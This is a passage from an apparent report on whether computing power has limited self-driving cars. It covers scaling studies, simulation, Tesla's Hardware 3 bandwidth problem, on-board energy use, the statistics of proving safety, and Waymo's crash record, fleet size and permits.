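The researchers think that the full grid let the planner memorise irrelevant landmarks. The open-loop error hardly changed between the first row and the fourth, so a team that relied on it would have missed the improvement. In a separate test on real driving data, training their model took the equivalent of 570 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Even at $3 an hour, the price assumed earlier for a faster chip, that would cost about $1,700.

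Choosing better data also reduces the compute needed for training. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides recorded clips into groups, for example by city, and runs small experiments to estimate how quickly each group improves a driving score and by how much at most. If clips from Las Vegas could add up to two points quickly and clips from Pittsburgh could add up to four points slowly, the method would start with Las Vegas and switch once another Pittsburgh clip would help more than another Las Vegas clip. On a collection of 4,601 ten-second clips, or less than 13 hours of driving, the method matched the result of training on everything with 42% fewer clips. The reduction could be larger or smaller for a company with millions of hours.

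Scaling up has not always worked. Baniodeh and colleagues mention experiments at Nuro, another self-driving company, in which the largest models overfitted. But those experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Waymo found steady gains with far more compute and data.

### Simulation as a use for compute

A simulator lets a developer use compute to generate driving experience, including the mistakes and recoveries that recordings lack. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources of experience in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. One model imitated recorded drivers, and its gains levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. Another learned by reinforcement in a simulator, with no more than 10,000 scenes as starting points. It had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

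To see what the networks had learned, the researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict, from a network's internal numbers, where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. More training data raised the average score and made the networks better at ignoring distant cars. It did not fix the weakness that matters most in an emergency, which is that information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late in near-collisions. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to match the correct prediction, the planned path became safer. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, even though this should have made the task easier.

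In self-play, copies of one driving model share the simulated roads and learn from one another's behaviour. *SimScale* (2025) describes models trained this way that transferred well to real traffic without further training. Most such simulators represent vehicles as simple shapes on a map, which makes them fast but of little use for training a network that works from camera images. The project behind *SimScale* instead reconstructs realistic sensor views from recorded drives. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to end-to-end models. Producing and processing images takes much more compute than moving shapes, so developers who want both realism and large amounts of practice can use very large amounts of compute.

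World models are another use for training compute. At each moment, a recorded drive normally gives a network only a few numbers to learn from: where the human steered and how fast the car went. A network that also has to predict the next video frames gets far more information from the same recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) presents this as a way to change how driving models scale with data, and *SimScale* also says video prediction makes each hour of data more useful.

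World models follow scaling laws too. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a world model from the British company Wayve, which predicted the model's final loss from smaller networks. These had between a ten-thousandth and a tenth of the model's parameters, and all were trained with less than a twentieth of its compute. A developer can therefore estimate a large run's final loss before paying for it.

Wayve's 2023 model had about 6.5 billion parameters. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a plan for a video model with 9 billion, the largest that could be trained on a single machine with four H100 chips. Such a machine would cost about $8,600 a month to rent at $3 per chip an hour. Computing power limited the model's size, but a small team could now train a larger network than one of the field's leading companies had described three years earlier.

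### What companies spend and whether it decides who leads

In October 2026, Tesla said it intended to have 400 megawatts of computing capacity for AI training by the end of the year, according to *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. If each megawatt supports as many chips as in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, this would equal about 360,000 H100 chips, slightly less than OpenAI had a year earlier. At peak speed, they could complete the largest training run in Waymo's study in about a second. So much capacity makes sense only for much heavier work, such as training on video and simulation. Tesla has not said how much of it is for driving rather than for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

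The same caution applies to Tesla's overall investment. The company lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from over $25 billion to over $20 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). This money also pays for factories that will make robots, robotaxis and chips. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed the saving to more efficient use of capital and said Tesla planned to fund most of the spending from its operating cash flow. An investment manager quoted by 财联社 asked whether Tesla had only postponed the spending or its robotaxi and robot projects were running late.

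Tesla's investment reduces its profits. Operating income fell 56% in the third quarter as spending on AI and Optimus rose, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*. Capital spending that quarter was still more than double what it was a year earlier. The lower forecast shows that Tesla's budget has limits, but not that the price of training compute has delayed its driving software.

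Waymo's published work gives no sign of such a delay either. Its researchers said their compute budget was too small to settle how closed-loop driving scales. But Waymo shares a parent company with Google, and a run with 100 times the compute of the researchers' largest would have cost very little by either company's standards. The researchers were more concerned about the amount and variety of their data, and about how much detail their perception system passed on.

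Among the best-funded companies, compute does not seem to have decided who leads. In 2025, the commentary *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* described Tesla as "notably behind Waymo" at running a taxi service, even though Tesla can build cars in large numbers and at lower cost. Both companies can afford large training runs, so this comparison does not show whether a company with little money could catch up. The research systems from Mercedes-Benz and others suggest that a small developer could train a competent planner for a few thousand dollars, but it would find it harder to pay for millions of hours of varied driving, or for enough realistic simulation to replace them. If simulation replaces recorded driving as the main source of experience, compute will become a larger share of the cost, and access to it could matter more than it has so far.

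## Self-driving: the computer in the car, rare events and proof of safety

A driving model has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits how much computing it can use. It also has to handle events so rare that the training data may contain none of them, and the company has to convince regulators and passengers that the model can do so. A larger training cluster does not remove these limits.

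### What a tenth of a second costs

At 30 metres a second, or 67 miles an hour, a car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its brakes slow it by 7 metres a second every second, it needs about 64 metres to stop. A car that brakes as soon as an obstacle appears 64 metres ahead therefore stops just in time, but if its computer takes 100 milliseconds longer to react, it hits the obstacle at nearly 15 miles an hour.

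Human drivers usually take a second or more to react, so a computer can be fairly slow and still react sooner. But some methods that help language models with hard problems take far too long for driving. At 108 km/h, a car would travel 300 metres while its model reasoned for ten seconds. A car also cannot rely on a large model in a data centre for steering and braking, as a phone can for a difficult translation, because the mobile connection adds delay and sometimes fails.

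Better software can shorten the delay on existing chips. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes by itself under the driver's supervision. For one version in April 2026, Tesla rewrote the compiler, the program that turns a neural network into instructions for the chip. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), this made the car react 20% faster. If the earlier reaction time was 100 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 60 centimetres less before reacting.

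### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla's Hardware 3 is the best-documented case of a car computer that could not run newer deep learning models. Tesla installed it in cars from early 2019 to early 2023, and many owners paid thousands of dollars for software that was supposed to let the car drive itself one day. In April 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that millions of these cars lacked the computers and cameras to drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

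Musk named memory bandwidth as the limiting factor, as Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars, reported. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory. Most of a large network doesn't fit on the chip itself, so the chip has to read the parameters from memory each time it runs the network. The table uses bandwidth figures from IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, and assumes that each parameter takes up one byte:

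| Computer | Bandwidth per chip | Parameters the chip can read in 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as Tesla described it in 2019 | 68 gigabytes a second | 6.8 billion |
| Hardware 3, as implied by Musk in 2026 | 28 gigabytes a second | 2.8 billion |
| AI4, its successor | 224 gigabytes a second | 22.4 billion |

The practical limits are lower, since the chip also has to move camera images and intermediate results. Even a small model can be too slow if it works in many steps. The largest planner in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million parameters, which Hardware 3 could read in about 4 milliseconds at the lower speed. But this type of planner produces a path one token at a time, and the chip may have to read much of the network again for each token. For the 22 tokens in Waymo's 11-second predictions, that could take more than 90 milliseconds on Hardware 3, compared with about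 12 on AI4.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new reason for Hardware 3's low bandwidth. Tesla had designed the computer to have a third of AI4's bandwidth, but it has only about an eighth. Musk blamed a part of the chip designed by another company, and said it looked like a hardware defect. He did not say when Tesla had found the problem, which affects about 4 million cars. Until then, Tesla had said that self-driving turned out to need more computing power than expected, according to IT之家.

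The earlier explanation fits Thompson's argument that demand for compute outgrows the hardware. The new one makes the case weaker evidence, because one faulty chip design is not a general trend. Even without the fault, though, Hardware 3 would have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and AI4 has not been enough so far either. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expects unsupervised driving to reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year".

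Upgrading a fleet is much harder than upgrading a data centre, because mechanics have to work on every car. Musk planned to replace the computer and all the cameras in each car at "micro factories" that Tesla would set up in major cities. At a purely illustrative price of $2,000 a car, refitting 4 million cars would cost $8 billion, or two-fifths of the $20 billion that Tesla expects to invest in 2026. The actual cost would be lower because many owners never bought the software. As of October, Tesla had given no clear plan or date for free upgrades. In December Musk raised the possibility of a discount for FSD buyers who switch to a new car, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), which also mentioned possible lawsuits.

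### Fitting a large model into an old computer

Tesla has tried distillation, the method that translation companies use to make small models imitate large ones. In June 2026, it began releasing FSD v14 Lite, which copies the driving behaviour of the model for AI4. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* describes it as the first major update for Hardware 3 cars since early 2025. Drivers still have to supervise it.

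Distillation lets an old car benefit from training its own computer could not have supported, but the smaller model loses some of the larger one's ability. Running it can also push the car's hardware to its limits. Many owners reported that their computers overheated or failed after the update, and some needed replacements, according to OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. These reports show that a problem exists, but not how many of the 4 million cars have it.

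Newer cars may face the same difficulty. Tesla plans a revised AI4 computer with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16, and Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) raises the possibility that today's AI4 cars will eventually be left behind too. The next chip, AI5, should have about ten times AI4's computing power and enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Chips are still improving quickly, but a car can stay on the road for well over a decade, so its owner may not benefit from the newer ones.

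### Energy for a worldwide fleet

The on-board computer also uses energy that could otherwise move the car. An electric car that needs 250 watt-hours per mile and averages 25 miles an hour in a city would use 6.25 kilowatts for driving. A computer drawing 0.84 kilowatts would shorten its range by about 12%, and one drawing 2.5 kilowatts by 29%.

In *Data Centers on Wheels*, Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022) of MIT estimated how much such computers would emit if self-driving cars became common. They multiplied the number of cars by the power of each computer, the hours of driving and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. A billion cars driving one hour a day with 0.84-kilowatt computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year and emit 0.14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as all the world's data centres did in 2018. With 2.5-kilowatt computers, 335 million cars would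 emit the same amount.

They also found that, among vehicle chips in production or announced for 2019 to 2025, the number of operations per unit of energy doubled about every 2.8 years. If the computing work in each car doubled every three years, the two trends would nearly cancel out, and total emissions would rise with the number of cars. With 95% of vehicles self-driving, efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions in 2050 at the 2018 data-centre level.

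These estimates depend on a guess about the software. Sudhakar and colleagues assumed that a car would run a neural network separately on the images from each camera, up to 60 times a second. A design that combines the camera images early and discards irrelevant detail, as the Mercedes-Benz planner did with most of its grid, could need much less computing. But Sudhakar and colleagues also noted that developers might accept a much larger network for a small gain in accuracy, because safety is important.

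Energy is not holding back robotaxis today. Running 0.84-kilowatt computers in 4,000 of them at the same time would take 3.4 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity that Tesla planned for AI training by the end of 2026. The computers in a billion self-driving cars would draw about 35 gigawatts on average, comparable to what AI data centres already use. That would matter for the climate and electricity supply, but only after self-driving had succeeded on a far larger scale than today.

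### Why average error says little about safety

Human drivers in the United States cause so few deaths per mile that a good average score is almost no evidence that a self-driving car is safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. A car that averages 25 miles an hour and plans its path ten times a second makes 1,440 plans per mile, or about 132 billion in 92 million miles. If one plan in ten billion led to a death, the car would kill people about 13 times as often as human drivers do.

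Failures this rare barely change an average. Suppose a planner's path is wrong by 100 metres once in a million miles of driving. Over 1.44 billion plans, that mistake adds less than a ten-millionth of a metre to the average error. The open-loop tests that researchers use to compare driving models could not detect it, and a developer who trained a larger network to reduce the average error would have little reason to think the mistake had gone away.

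Rare events are also hard to learn from. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study covered 5.6 million miles, so an event that occurs once every 10 million miles has only a 43% chance of appearing in them, and more training compute would not change that. A developer can build such events in a simulator, but somebody has to think of them first or find them in real traffic. Compute may help indirectly if, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested, general-purpose models give the car enough common sense to deal with something new.

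The accident that did most to damage Cruise, once Waymo's nearest rival, shows how strange such events can be. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor crash, and nothing suggests that a faster chip would have corrected the misclassification. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the service a little over a year later.

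Other failures involve situations that are rare for one car but common for a fleet. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. In the San Francisco power cut later that month, each car could handle a dark traffic light, but too many sent confirmation requests to the remote staff at the same time. Testing one car at a time at a dark light would not have revealed this problem.

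Tesla says FSD v15, which it began releasing in North America on 21 November 2026, handles critical safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version, according to 凤凰网科技. If this meant 25 times fewer failures, it would add about 1.4 "nines" in Karpathy's account of reliability. But the figure is for selected scenarios and is not a crash rate on public roads, so overall safety could have improved much less.

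### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. The simplest version assumes that they have no fatal crashes during the test:

1. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n, if the miles are independent.
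2. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, the test has to be long enough that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of passing it. This means (1 − F)^n = 0.05.
3. Solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). For very small F, this is almost exactly 3/F.

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

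A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, since the fleet would then have to show that its one death was not part of a worse pattern. Measuring the rate itself takes even longer. To know it to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. The same formulas give much smaller distances for less serious events:

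| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event, for 95% confidence | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them. That was true of the test fleets of the time. Google's 55 cars, for example, had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years.

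A large commercial fleet shortens the time needed to drive these distances. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone, or about a million miles every three days. At that rate, it would drive 275 million miles in about two years and 8.8 billion in 66 years. If its mileage doubled every year, it would reach 8.8 billion in a little over six years.

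The formula treats all the miles as if the same driver had driven them, but Waymo and Tesla change their software often. A new version could be worse in some rare situation, so miles driven by the old one are weaker evidence about it. But a company that restarted the count with every release would never reach 275 million miles. Engineers rely on simulation, test tracks and the fleet's record on less serious crashes to judge a new version. Simulation needs compute and can support a safety case, but only real driving can show whether the simulator leaves out something important.

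The human rate of 1.09 covers all vehicles on all roads, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities that their operators have chosen, so comparing them with the national average could make them look safer or more dangerous than they are.

### What the crash record shows

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the cities where it operates. In figures from early 2026, Waymo reported large reductions for every type of crash it listed. Dividing the number of avoided crashes by the percentage gives roughly how many crashes human drivers would have had, and subtracting gives the number involving Waymo's cars:

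| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 92% | 38 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 83% | 277 | 47 |
| Any injury | 82% | 663 | 119 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% | 67 | 5 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 85% | 46 | 7 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 81% | 31 | 6 |

These differences are too large to be luck. If Waymo had three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from less than one to about nine, so the reduction would be at least 77% if the human benchmark is right. This is strong evidence of a large improvement over average drivers on injuries. The table doesn't show whether Waymo also causes fewer deaths, because its most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries and has only three crashes.

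Waymo ran the comparison and chose the benchmark. Its own researchers also wrote an earlier version, which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Airbag deployments are probably the most reliable measure in the table, since counting them depends less on somebody reporting the crash than counting minor injuries does.

Whether self-driving cars appear safer than human drivers can depend on what counts as a crash. California's regulator counted 201 collisions involving Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about three times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's study, 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. But the regulator includes any contact, however slight, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. Kalra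 and Paddock cited one estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

Changes in the same count over time are more informative. Waymo had 291 collisions over about 28 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a rate per mile roughly two-fifths lower than in the previous quarter. Part of the drop could come from a change in where and when the cars drove, since a larger share of the miles had no passenger. But collisions per ride also fell, by 29%.

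### How far robotaxis had spread by late 2026

Waymo's public service, which had begun in Phoenix alone, reached 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026 with launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo does not publish the size of each fleet, but Bloomberg has estimated it:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo vehicles | Service area in square kilometres |
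|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | more than 860 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 310 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | more than 900 |
| Austin | more than 300 | more than 390 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | more than 260 |
| Miami | more than 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | more than 50 | 150 |
| Houston | more than 50 | 130 |

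These ten fleets total at least 3,600 cars, almost three-quarters of them in the three largest fleets. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) to five of its service areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

In September 2026, passengers in California took 1.53 million driverless rides with Waymo, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. Growth within 2026 was slower. September's weekly total was only 8% above April's peak, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second. Hubbard links the summer dip to a pause of more than two months in Waymo's freeway service, which resumed at the end of July.

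Tesla, by contrast, runs its robotaxis on the same software that it intends to give to private owners, and 1.7 million people worldwide already pay for the supervised version. Tesla therefore has far more cars collecting data than Waymo, but none of these customers' cars counts as a robotaxi. Baidu runs the largest service outside the United States, in China, and reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. In September 2026 Waymo provided about 357,000 a week in California alone.

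### Remote help, empty cars and the cost of a ride

Waymo's cars still need help from people. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff in California assisted stopped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. If Waymo released better driving models over those months, they did not noticeably reduce the need for help, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

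This help may cost less than it seems. The California total is about 73 requests an hour. If each took five minutes, they would occupy about six people on average. The company needs many more to cover emergencies such as the San Francisco power cut, and it also pays people to clean, charge and recover cars. Still, answering routine questions at this rate is unlikely to determine whether robotaxis make money, although Rodney Brooks expected human intervention to do so.

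Empty driving could be a larger expense. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left cars badly distributed. Waymo pays for electricity, wear and remote help on the empty miles and earns nothing from them.

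A robotaxi can justify a much more expensive computer than a private car can. California's 51,000 daily rides and Bloomberg's estimate of at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles imply at most about 24 rides per car each day. If a car gave 20 rides a day for five years, or 36,500 rides in total, a purchase price of $100,000 would add $2.74 to the cost of each ride, and a better computer costing an extra $10,000 would add 27 cents. A private buyer would have to pay the whole $10,000 for a car that might drive for an hour a day. The limits of the on-board computer therefore matter much more to Tesla's plan for customers' cars than to a company that runs its own fleet.

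### Permits

Regulators have sometimes determined how quickly self-driving services could expand. In mid-August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The area covered by the company's filings grew from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would introduce the service there gradually. After receiving the permit, it still needed cars, local preparation and customers in those counties.

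Approval also varies by place and type of service. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tesla's supervised software gained approval in Finland and Italy in the last quarter of 2026. A regulator that approves a supervised system can rely on the driver to catch mistakes. To approve a robotaxi, it needs evidence about the car alone, and a company can collect most of that evidence only by driving. Companies that already have a permit somewhere therefore have an advantage, because the miles they drive in Phoenix or San Francisco help them win approval in the next city.

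### How much of the delay came from computing

Companies had forecast a much faster start. In 2018, Waymo and Jaguar planned to build up to 20,000 robotaxis in two years, enough for a million trips a day. When Tesla presented Hardware 3 in April 2019, Musk said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. More than seven years later, Waymo has several thousand cars, and Hardware 3 will never drive a car unsupervised. Brooks's forecasts were much closer for the early years, but growth has since been faster than he expected. By September 2026, Waymo had already passed the total of ten cities it had promised for that year.

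Onboard computing was a decisive limit for Hardware 3 cars, whether Tesla underestimated the need or received a faulty chip. It cannot fully explain Tesla's delay, because owners of cars with AI4, which has about eight times the effective bandwidth, are still waiting. The price of training compute, the subject of the MIT forecast, seems to have mattered even less. Tesla could afford to train a larger model but then had to shrink it to fit the car.

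Waymo's history suggests that factors other than compute slowed its progress. It was carrying passengers without safety drivers in Phoenix in 2019, so the computers of the time could already support a driverless service in an easy area. A denser city may have needed better models and faster chips, and Waymo's scaling study suggests that more training compute would have helped. But the company didn't reach a million miles without anyone at the wheel until January 2023. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that was too few miles to show even that its cars injured people no more often than human drivers, and cheaper compute could not have made up the difference.

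The causes of the growth since then are harder to separate. Better models, which are partly due to compute, probably allowed Waymo to enter more cities. Once it had enough cars on the road, it also gathered evidence much faster, which helped it win permission to expand. Growth in California slowed in 2026, at the same time as the freeway pause and an increase in empty cars, neither of which a shortage of computing power would explain.
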